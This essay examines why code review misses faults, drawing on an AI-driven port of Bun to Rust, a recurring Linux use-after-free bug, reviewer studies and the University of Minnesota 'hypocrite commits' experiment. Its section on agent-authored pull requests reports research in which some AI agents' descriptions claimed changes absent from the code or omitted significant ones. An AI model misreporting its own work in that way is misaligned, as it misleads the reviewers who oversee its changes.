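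In data from real projects, Rahman and colleagues found the lowest rate of later bug fixes, 35%, in pull requests with ten files. The rate was more than 60% for those with two or three files and about 59% for those with more than twenty. They define a defect loosely, so this is a poor reason to make small changes larger. Their figures on comments are easier to interpret. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds throughout, the odds for a file in a twenty-file pull request are about a fifth of those for a file in a two-file pull request (0.913¹⁸ ≈ 0.19).

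### Reviewing half a million lines

Coding agents can produce changes far larger than any that these researchers gave to reviewers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one that Sumner directed in May 2026. He created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and kept having memory errors, so Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. The port took 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude working at once. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his employer has an interest in how well the port turned out.

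The size of the old code gives a rough idea of how long a person would need to read the new version:

| Lines to read | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Hours for each day of the port |
|---|---|---|
| 535,496 (the original Zig) | about 1,340 | 122 |
| 1,009,272 (lines the merged diff added) | about 2,520 | 229 |

Even on the lower estimate, 15 people would have had to read for eight hours a day, weekends included, to keep up. If each person could manage only two 90-minute sessions a day, the team would have needed about 40 people. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would have taken one person more than three hours to read. These figures are based on one person reading each line once, at twice the speed Kemerer and Paulk found effective.

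Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, they made almost 1.4 million checks. He merged the port only after the whole suite passed on all six supported platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

Claude also reviewed its own work, with at least two further instances looking for reasons why each change was wrong. Sumner says these reviewers received only the diff and none of the reasoning behind it, although in an early trial on three files they also compared the Rust with the original Zig. In one case they noticed that the new code would free memory while another library was still using it. Sumner checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, but he does not claim that anyone read all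 of it.

After the merge, his team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing Bun's parsers around the clock with automatically generated input. Willison (2026) confirmed that the Rust version was running inside Claude Code, but noted on 19 July that it had not yet appeared in a regular Bun release.

Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke because of it, and says his team has fixed them all. That is a small number for half a million lines, but it leaves out defects nobody has found, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The port was also unusually easy to check because, unlike a new feature, it had an old program and existing tests that defined the right behaviour.

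Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, the Zig version called a function inside an `assert`, which checks that a result is as expected. The port used Rust's `debug_assert!` and kept the rest of the line almost unchanged, so it would have looked like a faithful translation to someone comparing the two lines. But Zig runs the function in every build, while Rust removes the entire line from the builds that users receive. This broke a feature that updates web pages while developers edit them in some React projects, although the feature still worked in debug builds.

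## What does a diff leave out about a change's effects and intent?

Even a small change can be hard to judge if the fact that matters is in a file the change doesn't touch. In January 2014, the Linux kernel developers accepted a patch that added a single line. It looked like a routine cleanup, but it could make the kernel use memory it had already freed. The fault was accidental and lasted five years. The public catalogue of security vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2019-12819.

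### One added line in Linux

The kernel keeps a record in memory for each MDIO bus, a link through which it controls network hardware. A network driver creates the record and passes it to `mdiobus_register()`, which calls `device_register()` to add the bus to the kernel's devices. The kernel counts how many parts of its code still use each device. Calling `put_device()` lowers that count by one, and when the count reaches zero, the kernel frees the record's memory.

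Kurusa (2013), in *[PATCH 0/4] treewide*, pointed out that if `device_register()` fails, the count stays at one and the kernel never frees the record, which leaks memory. Kurusa hadn't seen this happen, but proposed to prevent it by calling `put_device()` after a failure. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2013), a senior kernel maintainer, endorsed the patch on the mailing list the next day. Linus Torvalds committed it on 31 January 2014.

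The code below is simplified, with comments added. Only the first part comes from the file in the diff.

```
 /* mdio_bus.c, the file in the diff */
 err = device_register(&bus->dev);
 if (err) {
+    put_device(&bus->dev);      /* frees the record */
     return -EINVAL;
 }

 /* a network driver, not in the diff */
 if (mdiobus_register(bus) != 0)
     mdiobus_free(bus);          /* tries to free it again */
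```

If `device_register()` fails, the new line frees the record and `mdiobus_register()` returns an error to the driver. The driver then cleans up as it did before the change, by calling `mdiobus_free()`. That function reads the record to free it, but the record's memory has already been freed.

This kind of fault is called a use-after-free, in which a program frees memory and then keeps using it. The kernel may have since given that memory to other code, so the first program can read or overwrite data that isn't its own. This often causes a crash, but sometimes an attacker can choose what goes into the freed memory and so influence what the program does next. NVD's *CVE-2019-12819 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists denial of service as the consequence of this particular fault.

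Kurusa's description stated that the new line would free the record, but to find the fault, a reviewer also needed to know that drivers free it themselves when registration fails. That code was in the drivers' own files, and the diff showed only three lines on either side of the new one.

Bjorn Helgaas, one of the reviewers, suggested putting the call inside `device_register()` and noted that some callers would then need changes "to avoid double puts". Kurusa's line created much the same problem for the callers of `mdiobus_register()`, but Helgaas was writing about his own alternative, and nobody connected his warning to Kurusa's line.

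The fault lasted so long partly because registering a bus rarely fails. Yue (2019), in *[PATCH] mdio_bus*, reported it after a fuzzing run, in which a program feeds the kernel many automatically generated operations. A memory checker detected `mdiobus_free()` reading a record that `put_device()` had already freed. Yue noted that most drivers call `mdiobus_free()` after a failed registration, and proposed deleting Kurusa's line.

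### The same line in 2021

Deleting the line fixed the crash but left the leak that Kurusa had wanted to prevent. In September 2021 another developer, Xu (2021), in *[PATCH] net*, proposed adding the same line back to the same function. Andrew Lunn, who had approved removing it in 2019, approved adding it back about eleven hours later, and the maintainers applied the patch the next day.

Xu's diff didn't show that anyone had previously removed the line. Git keeps that history, but a reviewer has to look it up. Xu's description also contained less than Kurusa's. It mentioned lowering a count for cleanup but not that this would free the record. A line that determines what happens when the count reaches zero was a few lines above the change, just outside the diff's context.

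The day after the maintainers applied the patch, Dan Carpenter objected that it would make many drivers crash, and he pointed to one function that showed why. He also gave two reasons for suspicion that reviewers could have checked within the patched file. None of the patched function's other error paths called `put_device()`, and code that didn't allocate a piece of memory shouldn't free it. He thought a leak was better than a crash, and that this leak would occur only if someone deliberately made registration fail.

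Skripkin (2021), in *[PATCH v4 1/2] Revert "net: mdiobus: Fix memory leak in __mdiobus_register"*, removed Xu's line. According to Skripkin, the kernel should call `put_device()` after a failure, but `mdiobus_free()` can do so if `mdiobus_register()` first marks the record correctly. Keeping Xu's line as well would make the call happen twice. Skripkin also found that the automated leak report in Xu's description concerned a different leak in the same function. The report was genuine, so it made the patch look well supported, but the patch didn't fix the reported leak. The maintainers applied the revert, according to a message on the mailing list (2021).

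### Effects on code outside the diff

The Linux fault shows how changing a function can break its callers, the code that uses it. In the online shop, suppose `get_stock(item)` returns 0 for an item that the warehouse has never recorded. A developer changes it to return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because an unknown item isn't the same as one that has sold out. The diff looks like an improvement, but it doesn't show the product page, which is in an unchanged file and displays "sold out" only when the stock equals 0. `None` doesn't equal 0, so the page now offers unknown items for sale.

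Two pieces of code can also affect each other through shared data, even if neither calls the other. Suppose a developer adds `items.sort()` to find the cheapest item and apply a coupon to it. In Python this rearranges the original list, whereas `sorted(items)` makes a new one. The packing code uses the same list and prints labels in its order, so the labels now go on the wrong parcels. The diff shows the sorting but not what else uses the list.

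Such effects are harder to notice in error paths, the code that runs only after something has gone wrong. The shop's checkout function reserves an item, charges the customer's card and releases the reservation if the payment failed. A developer adds an early exit for declined cards. The function now exits before it reaches the line that releases the reservation, which is 20 lines further down and outside the diff. Each declined card therefore leaves one more item reserved and unavailable. CI will still pass if the tests use only cards that work.

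### Effects that depend on how the program runs

Reading more code doesn't always help, because the same lines can behave differently depending on what else is happening. Consider this code for selling an item:

```
if stock[item] > 0:
    stock[item] -= 1
```

Code that checks the stock and then reduces it works if the shop serves one customer at a time. If two people buy the last item at the same time, both requests may check the stock before either one reduces it, and the shop sells the item twice. Whether this race condition can occur depends on how many copies of the program the server runs, and on whether other code makes one request wait for the other.

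A change's effects can depend just as much on configuration. A new line might calculate a price as `price * (1 + TAX_RATE)`, which is correct on the developer's computer, where the rate is 0.2. If the live shop stores the same rate as 20, meaning 20 percent, a 10-dollar book will cost 210 dollars. Many companies keep live settings out of the repository, so the reviewer may not find them there. The `debug_assert!` fault in the Bun port likewise depended on how developers built the program.

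A change to a dependency, which is code the project takes from someone else, can also be a one-line diff. When a developer updates the shop's payment library from version 2 to version 3, the diff shows only the changed version number, not the thousands of lines that may differ between the two versions. Perhaps version 3 automatically retries a payment when the bank doesn't answer. The shop's own code already does that, so the two together might charge a customer twice.

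Performance depends on quantities that the diff doesn't contain. A loop that calls `get_price(item)` looks the same whether the function reads from memory or queries a database. At five milliseconds per query, a basket of ten items takes 50 milliseconds, too short to notice. A wholesale order with 10,000 items takes 50 seconds, long enough that the customer may leave. A reviewer needs to know what the function does and how large orders get.

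Review pages also hide some of the changes themselves. They often collapse files that a tool generated, and for many binary files they can show only that something changed. Suppose the shop's website uses a compressed JavaScript file that a tool builds from readable source code, and a pull request changes both. The reviewer reads the source, but the review page doesn't confirm that the compressed file, which customers run, was built from it. A reviewer who leaves that file collapsed can't tell a correct build from an old copy, a faulty build or a malicious edit.

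### The purpose of a change

Even a reviewer who knows every effect of a change needs to know whether those effects were wanted. The earlier coupon change caps the discount at the price of the basket. If, under the shop's terms, customers get store credit for the rest of the coupon, the code is wrong even though it matches its description. The requirement may be in an issue or a contract, or it may be unwritten. Even with the documentation available, many reviewers missed the discount fault that Fregnan and colleagues planted.

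A diff also leaves out the alternatives its author considered and rejected. In the 2013 discussion, Kroah-Hartman gave his reasons for not moving `put_device()` into `device_register()`. He thought it odd for a function to free memory that its caller had passed to it, because callers in the kernel are usually responsible for cleaning up after errors. The move would also have required changing a great many callers in one patch. Neither reason appears in the commit, so someone who has the same idea years later will have to find the old emails or repeat the discussion.

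Missing edits are harder to find than wrong ones because a diff lists only what the author changed. Suppose a pull request lets customers pay with gift cards and correctly updates the checkout, the receipt and the order history. The refund code still assumes that every customer paid by bank card. That file isn't in the diff, so nothing prompts the reviewer to think of refunds, whereas Fagan's inspectors had checklists to prompt them.

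A change can also hide a bug by editing a test. Suppose one of the shop's tests uses a 50-dollar coupon on a 30-dollar basket and expects a total of 0. A new change breaks this and produces −20. The author can fix the code or change the expected total in the test to −20, and CI will pass either way. In the second case, the reviewer sees a small test edit and passing checks. Developers often have good reason to make such edits, since a test has to change when the requirement does. Only someone who knows the requirement can tell whether the edit is correct or hides a bug.

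### What reviewers look for

Tao, Dang and colleagues (2012), in *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?*, carried out a large study at Microsoft of what developers need to know to understand a change, because nobody had examined the question systematically. Al Safwan (2018), in *Unfolding the Rationale for Code Commits*, reports that developers in existing research rate the rationale, the reason for a change, among the most important things to know, and that it can be quite difficult to find. Davila and Nunes list missing rationale and unfamiliarity with the code among the main causes of the confusion that reviewers express in their comments.

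Comments show only the questions that reviewers chose to write down, so Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten people think aloud as they worked through 25 reviews from their own queues. Most had been recommended as excellent reviewers. The changes ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines. The study describes how people reach a decision but not how often they are right, because these were real reviews without planted defects.

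In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer began by working out what the change was for. In the other two, the reviewer already knew. The sources they mentioned most were the following:

| Source of information | Reviews (out of 25) |
|---|---|
| Title and description of the pull request | 21 |
| Issue tracker | 11 |
| Discussion on the pull request | 10 |
| Other pull requests | 5 |

Reviewers used these sources to form an idea of what the change should contain, then compared it with the code. If the two matched, the review went quickly. One reviewer said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see", and approved the change. Several said that reviews were easier if they had discussed the solution with the author before the work began.

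This way of working is efficient, but it relies heavily on the description. A reviewer who knows which changes to expect may notice that one is missing, such as the refund code in the gift-card example. If the description doesn't mention gift cards, the reviewer has little reason to expect a change to refunds.

Reviewers didn't always try to understand the whole change. Some read only the parts in their area of expertise, and others stopped when a change became too large to follow. One said that with a really big pull request he trusts CI, and if all the tests pass, he assumes the change doesn't affect current behavior. That assumption is only as reliable as the tests, and it fails if the author has edited them to fit the code.

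Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues report that the reviewers also had firm views on what needs little attention, and considered several things easy to review, including generated files, binary files, documentation and tests. Skimming these is a reasonable way to save effort, since most generated files are harmless and few reward careful reading. But a reviewer who skims the tests and then relies on their results has checked very little.

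Very small changes also seemed safe to the reviewers. One said that "not many things" can go wrong in one line, and that automated tools would already have caught most of them. That is probably true of most one-line changes, but not of the line in `mdiobus_register()`, which experienced kernel developers accepted twice.

### Asking an agent instead of a colleague

When a description isn't enough, reviewers can ask the author. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues found that what the author and reviewers understand together can matter more than whether any one reviewer understands the whole change. A reviewer may accept not following every detail because the author understands it or another reviewer has looked more closely. Reviewers also consider what they know about a colleague's expertise and way of working.

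A coding agent can reply to a question, often within minutes, and it may be better than a busy colleague at answering some questions. For example, it can search the repository and list the functions that call `get_stock()`, and the reviewer can check the list. Questions about intent are harder. If the reviewer asks why the coupon change rounds the total, a human author may remember that a customer once saw a price with nine decimal places. The agent may be answering in a new session, with only the code and the discussion to go on. Both the agent and the reviewer could suggest a plausible reason for the rounding, but neither can check whether it was the actual reason unless someone kept a record of the original session.

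People's memories are unreliable as well. During the discussion of the 2013 patch, Kurusa claimed that some drivers cleaned up after failed registrations in another way. Kroah-Hartman asked for an example, which led Kurusa to check. Kurusa found only one that resembled the claim and publicly corrected it, attributing the rest to false memory.

The developer who gave an agent its task can supply some of what the diff leaves out. They know what they asked for and may know why it's needed. But they may not know which alternatives the agent tried or why it left a file alone, especially if they haven't read the code. In that case, no person has understood the change yet, so a reviewer who doesn't understand part of it can't rely on the developer to explain it.

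Reviewers may also lose the conversation that happens before the work begins. Reviewers in the 2025 study found it easier to review a change if they had agreed on the solution with its author beforehand. A team can do the same with an agent by writing the plan in an issue that the reviewer sees before the change. If a developer only gives the agent a prompt, the reviewer may first learn of the change from the pull request.

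### Descriptions that do not match the code

Since reviewers depend so much on descriptions, it matters whether agents write accurate ones. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from AIDev, whose data end in August 2025. They gave each a similarity score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

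"Scope" measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. "File types" measures whether the change touches the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. "Task type" measures whether the wording fits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues flagged the 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61.

They checked the method against 600 pull requests that two of them labelled by hand. The score identified 55% of the clear mismatches in that sample, and 26% of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. If those error rates held for the whole dataset, the true number of mismatches would be about 550 (406 × 0.742 ÷ 0.548), or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. Both figures leave out descriptions that were only partly wrong.

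| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Overall, projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues conclude that unreliable descriptions undermine trust, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish cause. Most of the difference comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only eight of them accepted. Projects accepted 107 of the 172 flagged pull requests from the other four agents, or 62%. The overall difference is therefore weak evidence that reviewers usually notice when a description is wrong.

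Copilot's mismatches may have been unusually easy to spot. Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand and found that 74% of those written by Copilot claimed changes that weren't in the code. They advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers of unfinished work, which suggests that some of these pull requests contained little more than a plan. A reviewer can reject such a pull request without understanding the project.

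Across all agents, 45% of the mismatched descriptions included changes that weren't in the diff, and 22% left out significant changes. The omissions are probably more dangerous. A reviewer who looks for a new test mentioned in the description will notice if it's missing, but they have to discover an unmentioned change to how the shop stores passwords among the other lines of the diff.

The score doesn't measure whether a description is right about what the code does. Kurusa's description was short, suited a one-line change and used the language of a bug fix, so it would probably have passed. It accurately described what the line did but left out what the drivers would do next. The share of agents' descriptions that mislead reviewers about a change's effects could therefore be much higher than 2%, and it can't be estimated from this study.

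### How often reviewers open other files

Reviewers can also open files outside the diff, and they could have found the Linux fault that way. The drivers' code was public, and anyone who searched for calls to `mdiobus_register()` could have seen what happened after a failure. Carpenter looked in 2021 and found the problem, but the maintainers had already applied the patch.

Nobody seems to have counted how often reviewers look beyond the diff. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues report that their participants often left the review to explore the codebase or test the change. They give no count for exploring, but their records show testing in four of 25 reviews. The ten reviewers approved five changes during the sessions without testing any of them. Four of those five were 41 lines or shorter, and the reviewers may have known the code well, which makes approving them untested less careless. The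 reviewers were also experienced and knew they were being watched, which one said may have made him more thorough, so ordinary reviewers might look beyond the diff less often.

Review tools can make it tedious to look beyond the diff, though better tools can shorten the search. *CG-Diff* (2026), which tests an alternative way of displaying changes, describes how participants using GitHub tried to find where a function was defined or what called it. One searched by hand for each call. Another relied on the browser's search, which covers only the current page and so can't find a caller in an unchanged file. A third spent considerable time looking for one function and gave up. These few cases don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a reviewer can look for the missing fact and still not find it.

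A reviewer also has to know what to look for outside the diff. Opening files at random is of little use in a project the size of Linux, and the diff for `mdiobus_register()` didn't show that the drivers mattered. In the message, Carpenter traces what `put_device()` would do to the record and points to the drivers that go on using it. A reviewer who sees a tidy cleanup has no particular reason to trace its effects that far.

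Some of the missing facts aren't in any file. A reviewer could read the shop's entire repository without learning that the live server stores the tax rate as 20, that a wholesale customer orders 10,000 items at a time, or that the manager promised store credit for unused coupons. The reviewer would have to look at the running system or ask somebody who knows.

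## What did the hypocrite-commits experiment on Linux show?

Kurusa's line in `mdiobus_register()` was an honest mistake. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu, a PhD student at the University of Minnesota, and his adviser Kangjie Lu deliberately sent Linux maintainers patches with similar faults to see whether reviewers would let them through. The maintainers approved none of the three patches, but they noticed the planted fault in only one. The other two stalled for other reasons.

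### The planned experiment

Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, define a "hypocrite commit" as a small patch that fixes a minor problem while creating a much more serious one. Each of their patches added one to four lines and was meant to create a use-after-free. A few lines can be enough when the kernel already contains either the freeing or the later use, since the patch only has to add the other.

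Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. They prepared three faulty patches and a correct version of each.
2. They emailed the faulty patches to the maintainers from an account that hid who they were.
3. They waited for a maintainer to reply with something like "looks good".
4. They immediately pointed out the fault, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and offered the correct version.

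They add that in all three cases the maintainers confirmed they would not go ahead with the incorrect patch. A reader would conclude from this that maintainers had approved all three patches before learning about the faults, but couldn't easily check, because the paper doesn't reproduce the emails and disguises the code to protect the maintainers' identities.

### What happened to each patch

The researchers released the patches and the replies in April 2021, in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper*. They had sent five patches under two invented names, "James Bond" and "George Acosta". One of the five, a firmware fix, was not part of the experiment. They say Wu accidentally sent it from the wrong account.

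| Patch | Sent in 2020 | Faulty? | Maintainers' response | Merged? | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4 August | No, according to the researchers | No reply shown | No | No |
| Console | 9 August | Yes | Rejected as a repeat of a reverted patch | No | Yes |
| Error message | 20 August | No | Approved | Yes | Yes |
| RapidIO | 20 August | Yes | Missed the planted fault but asked for other changes | No | Yes |
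| Flash chip | 21 August | Yes | Missed the planted fault but suggested another change | No | No |

The console patch changed a function that adds characters to a table. If the function couldn't get enough memory, the patch made it free part of the table, which the calling code went on using. Jiri Slaby, a maintainer, rejected the patch about seven hours later. He wrote that it reminded him of one that the maintainers had reverted in June 2019, but he didn't explain the fault.

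That earlier patch came from Zhang, who was unconnected with the experiment and was trying to fix a memory leak. An experienced kernel developer reviewed it and Kroah-Hartman committed it. Slaby caught the deliberate version of the same mistake a year later because he remembered the earlier patch. The supposed leak is listed in NIST's US vulnerability database as *CVE-2019-12379*, which is marked as disputed. Kroah-Hartman suggested adding a comment to the code, such as "this is fine, don't touch it!", so that people would stop trying to fix it. He also remarked on the name James Bond ("Nice name...") but didn't pursue it.

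The RapidIO patch added one line to a driver for a type of hardware link. The code below is simplified, with comments added:

```
 if (ret < 0) {
+    put_device(&chdev->dev);      /* may free the record */
     dev_err(&chdev->dev, ...);    /* prints an error using the record */
     ...
 }
```

If nothing else is using the device, the new line frees the record just before the error message uses it. Both lines are in the diff, so a reviewer who knows what `put_device()` does could suspect the fault.

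Dan Carpenter, who would object to the MDIO patch a year later, replied within five hours. He found a different use-after-free in the same error path, called the function's error handling "kind of rubbish" and listed several improvements. One was to move `put_device()` to a shared block of cleanup code that would run after the error message, which is where Wu and Lu also say the call belongs. This change would have removed the planted fault, although Carpenter never mentioned that fault. The researchers didn't send a new version.

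The flash-chip patch added calls in three error paths to lower a device's reference count, which tracks how much code is using the device. The driver's cleanup function already lowered the count, so it would have dropped twice and the kernel could have freed the device too early. Miquel Raynal, the maintainer who replied, missed this and suggested moving the three calls to one place, which would have kept the fault. The next day the patch's sender, "James Bond", wrote that he had rechecked the function and found his patch "meaningless" because the cleanup code already made the call.

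The error-message patch is the only one a maintainer approved. It made a driver print a message after disabling a device, and Wu and Lu thought that printing it would use freed memory. The thread appears under the name George Acosta (2020). The maintainer Herbert Xu (not the Xu who sent the 2021 MDIO patch) applied the patch after a week. "Acosta" then asked whether the message should come before the device was disabled, and Xu replied, "I don't think it matters." Xu was right, and the researchers later concluded that the patch was valid. Kroah-Hartman (2021) attributed their mistake to not understanding how such drivers work.

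### The paper's account and the emails

The emails contradict the procedure that Wu and Lu describe. Maintainers approved only one of the three patches in the paper, and that patch was harmless. The researchers said they would point out the fault after a patch was approved and offer a correct one, but they do this in none of the exchanges. The withdrawal of the flash-chip patch comes closest, but Raynal had not approved it and the paper leaves it out.

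Wu and Lu were right that none of their faulty patches became part of the kernel, but they never had to stop an approved patch from being merged. Slaby rejected the console patch, and the RapidIO patch lapsed when Wu and Lu didn't respond to Carpenter's comments.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, whose members include senior kernel developers, published its own report in May 2021. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, the Board found that kernel developers had caught or ignored the invalid patches and that no buggy code had reached the main kernel. This accurately describes what happened to the patches but is generous about the reviews, because two of the three faulty patches got replies that missed the planted fault.

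Some press coverage instead overstated how many submissions passed review. ITPro's *Security researchers criticised for project that deliberately added vulnerabilities to Linux* repeated another site's claim that about 60% had got past reviewers. The emails don't support this, since maintainers merged one patch out of five. The 60% may come from the paper's separate historical data, in which reviewers missed roughly that share of several kinds of fault. Shape of Code's *Software engineering experiments sell the idea not the results* (2021) criticised the paper for not reporting what happened to its three submissions, an omission that made such confusion more likely.

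### How much three patches can show

Reviewers found one of the three planted faults and approved none of the three patches. The first result concerns how well reviewers find faults, while the second concerns how easily faulty code gets into the kernel. A faulty patch can fail for reasons unrelated to the fault, such as the wrong coding style or a reviewer's question that nobody answered.

Three patches are far too few to estimate either rate. If maintainers approved half of all such patches, they would still turn down three in a row one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). The experiment therefore shows neither that kernel review reliably stops faulty patches nor that they easily get through.

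We also don't know whether the two reviewers who missed the planted faults would have caught them later. Carpenter and Raynal had both asked for changes, so they would probably have looked at a new version and might have found the fault then. The faults weren't typical, because Wu and Lu had deliberately picked places where a fault would be hard to see.

The misses show that even an expert reviewer can overlook a bug. Carpenter read the RapidIO patch closely enough to find another bug of the same kind in the same function, but his reply doesn't mention the one that the added line and the line below it create together. Finding one serious problem may make a reviewer more likely to miss another, because they already have a reason to send the patch back.

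### Catch rates in the kernel's history

The paper also includes historical data on faults that other people had introduced, presumably by accident, and this data covers far more cases than the experiment. According to Shape of Code, the paper should have been about the related data on how long such faults survive.

Wu and Lu collected two sets of use-after-free faults from January 2015 to August 2020. Maintainers had identified and blocked one set during review. The other set consisted of faults that had entered the kernel and that someone discovered later. From these they calculated a "catch rate":

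catch rate = faults caught ÷ (faults caught + faults merged)

| Faults | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.6% |
| In an error path | 42.0% |
| Involving aliases (two names for the same memory) | 38.4% |
| Involving implicit release (a function frees memory as a side effect) | 36.3% |
| Involving concurrency (code that can run at the same time) | 19.4% |

Concurrency faults have by far the lowest rate, which makes sense because a diff rarely shows what else might be running.

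The smaller differences between categories may mean little. Wu and Lu give the underlying counts for only one other category, indirect calls, in which maintainers caught five of nine faults. Without the remaining counts, nobody can tell whether the gap between 36.3% and 42.0% is due to chance. The categories probably also overlap, since the RapidIO fault involved both an error path and an implicit release.

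The baseline may also be too high. When Wu and Lu compared how long different faults had stayed in the kernel, they excluded from the baseline any faults that fuzzing had found. If they used the same baseline here, it omits many faults that reviewers missed but includes the ones they caught.

### Are the catch rates upper bounds?

Wu and Lu describe their catch rates as upper bounds because some merged faults remain undiscovered, and counting them would increase the denominator and lower the rate. Their reasoning about undiscovered faults is sound. Kurusa's fault went unnoticed for five years, and many of those merged in 2019 or 2020 had probably not been discovered by August 2020.

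But the records also omit some of the faults that review stopped. A reviewer may ask for a rewrite that happens to remove the fault, as Carpenter's advice would have done. An author may notice the fault while answering a question and withdraw the patch without saying why. Counting these cases would raise the rate.

Suppose the records contain 40 caught faults and 60 merged ones:

| Cases added to the recorded ones | Caught | Merged | Catch rate |
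|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 30 undiscovered merged faults | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| 60 unrecorded catches | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| Both | 100 | 90 | 53% |

The true catch rate is higher than the recorded one if catches make up a larger share of the missing cases than of the recorded cases. In the last row, 60 of the 90 missing cases (67%) are catches, compared with 40% of the recorded ones, so the rate rises. Nobody knows this share for Linux, so the published figures are estimates that could be too high or too low, and calling them upper bounds is unjustified.

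The low catch rate for concurrency faults is harder to explain away. For every 19 that maintainers were recorded as catching, about 81 entered the kernel. Even if every merged fault had been discovered, the rate would reach 50% only if maintainers had made more than three unrecorded catches for every recorded one.

A catch rate also leaves out faults that reviewers missed in patches that nobody merged, so it can differ from the detection rate. In the experiment, reviewers caught one planted fault and merged none, which gives a catch rate of 100% (1 ÷ (1 + 0)). The detection rate was only 33%.

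### The ethics dispute and the re-review

Neither the maintainers who reviewed the patches nor the project's leaders had agreed to take part. Wu and Lu admit they didn't consult the university's ethics board beforehand, because they thought they were studying a process rather than people. The board later agreed and exempted the work. Wu and Lu also apologised for wasting maintainers' time.

Wu had emailed the kernel developers on 27 August 2020, and the paper presents this email as reporting the findings to the community. In it, he asked in general terms how maintainers deal with bad patches but didn't mention that he had sent any. At the time, the flash-chip patch was still under discussion and the error-message patch was awaiting a decision.

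Commenters on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a notice on the Linux news site LWN, disagreed about whether the experiment was ethical. One was among four researchers who had complained to the conference that accepted the paper. He or she argued that any harm to people who haven't consented is unethical, including wasted time, and that the deception made it worse. Another commenter thought it absurd to compare a bad patch with medical experiments and likened the experiment to the fake phishing emails that companies send their staff. Someone replied that a company's management authorises those tests. The comparison suggests a better design, in which a few senior developers approve the experiment in advance and can stop any patch.

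The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another student in the group sent patches that appeared to fix nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that Kroah-Hartman suspected a second experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. In *An open letter to the Linux community*, the researchers explained that these patches came from an unrelated bug-finding project. Pavel Machek, a kernel developer, pointed out that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether the community owed the university an apology too. The researchers withdrew the paper, and the university accepted the Board's findings with one minor addition.

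Meanwhile, more than 80 developers re-reviewed the university's earlier patches, which its researchers had sent in good faith. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that Kroah-Hartman reverted 37 of more than 150 patches, while HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* counts nearly 400 submissions since 2018. The share reverted was therefore between 9% and 25%. Kroah-Hartman also removed the harmless error-message patch because its author had used a false name, so a revert doesn't always mean that a patch was faulty.

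Even so, the re-review provides better evidence about ordinary mistakes than the experiment does. Developers had accepted these patches, and others found problems when they later read them with suspicion. Much the same happened when Braz and colleagues told reviewers that a change contained a vulnerability. Routine review may miss faults that the same people could find if they had a reason to look.

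### What carries over to AI-written changes

The experiment involved deliberate deception by people, whereas an AI agent that makes an ordinary mistake isn't trying to hide it. Reviewers may find such mistakes more easily than carefully placed faults, but the difference may be smaller than it seems, because Zhang made almost exactly the same mistake by accident. The author's intent matters little to a reviewer who reads only the diff, since the lines are the same either way.

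The kernel's maintainers reached a similar conclusion when they discussed the affair that September. According to *Looking back at the UMN episode* (2021), Kees Cook, a member of the Advisory Board, thought the number of bugs depends almost entirely on how much code people write. Kroah-Hartman said the community has to get better at catching all bugs, intentional or not. If Cook is right, coding agents could add a lot of bugs by writing more code, even if each change is no worse than a person's.

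The outcome for the RapidIO and flash-chip patches may not carry over to patches written by coding agents. Those two never reached the kernel partly because their authors didn't send new versions. A coding agent can revise a patch within minutes and address every comment, so a request for changes is less likely to stop it. The revised patch may still contain a fault that the reviewer missed, depending on what the reviewer asked for. An agent that followed Carpenter's advice would have fixed the planted fault, but one that followed Raynal's would have tidied the patch and kept the fault.

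Few projects have reviewers like these. Slaby recognised the console patch because he remembered a revert from the previous year, and Carpenter had long experience of kernel error handling. A small project that receives a plausible fix from an agent may have nobody with comparable knowledge. But most projects are much simpler than the kernel, and many use languages that prevent use-after-free faults, so neither the 33% nor the historical catch rates should be applied to them.

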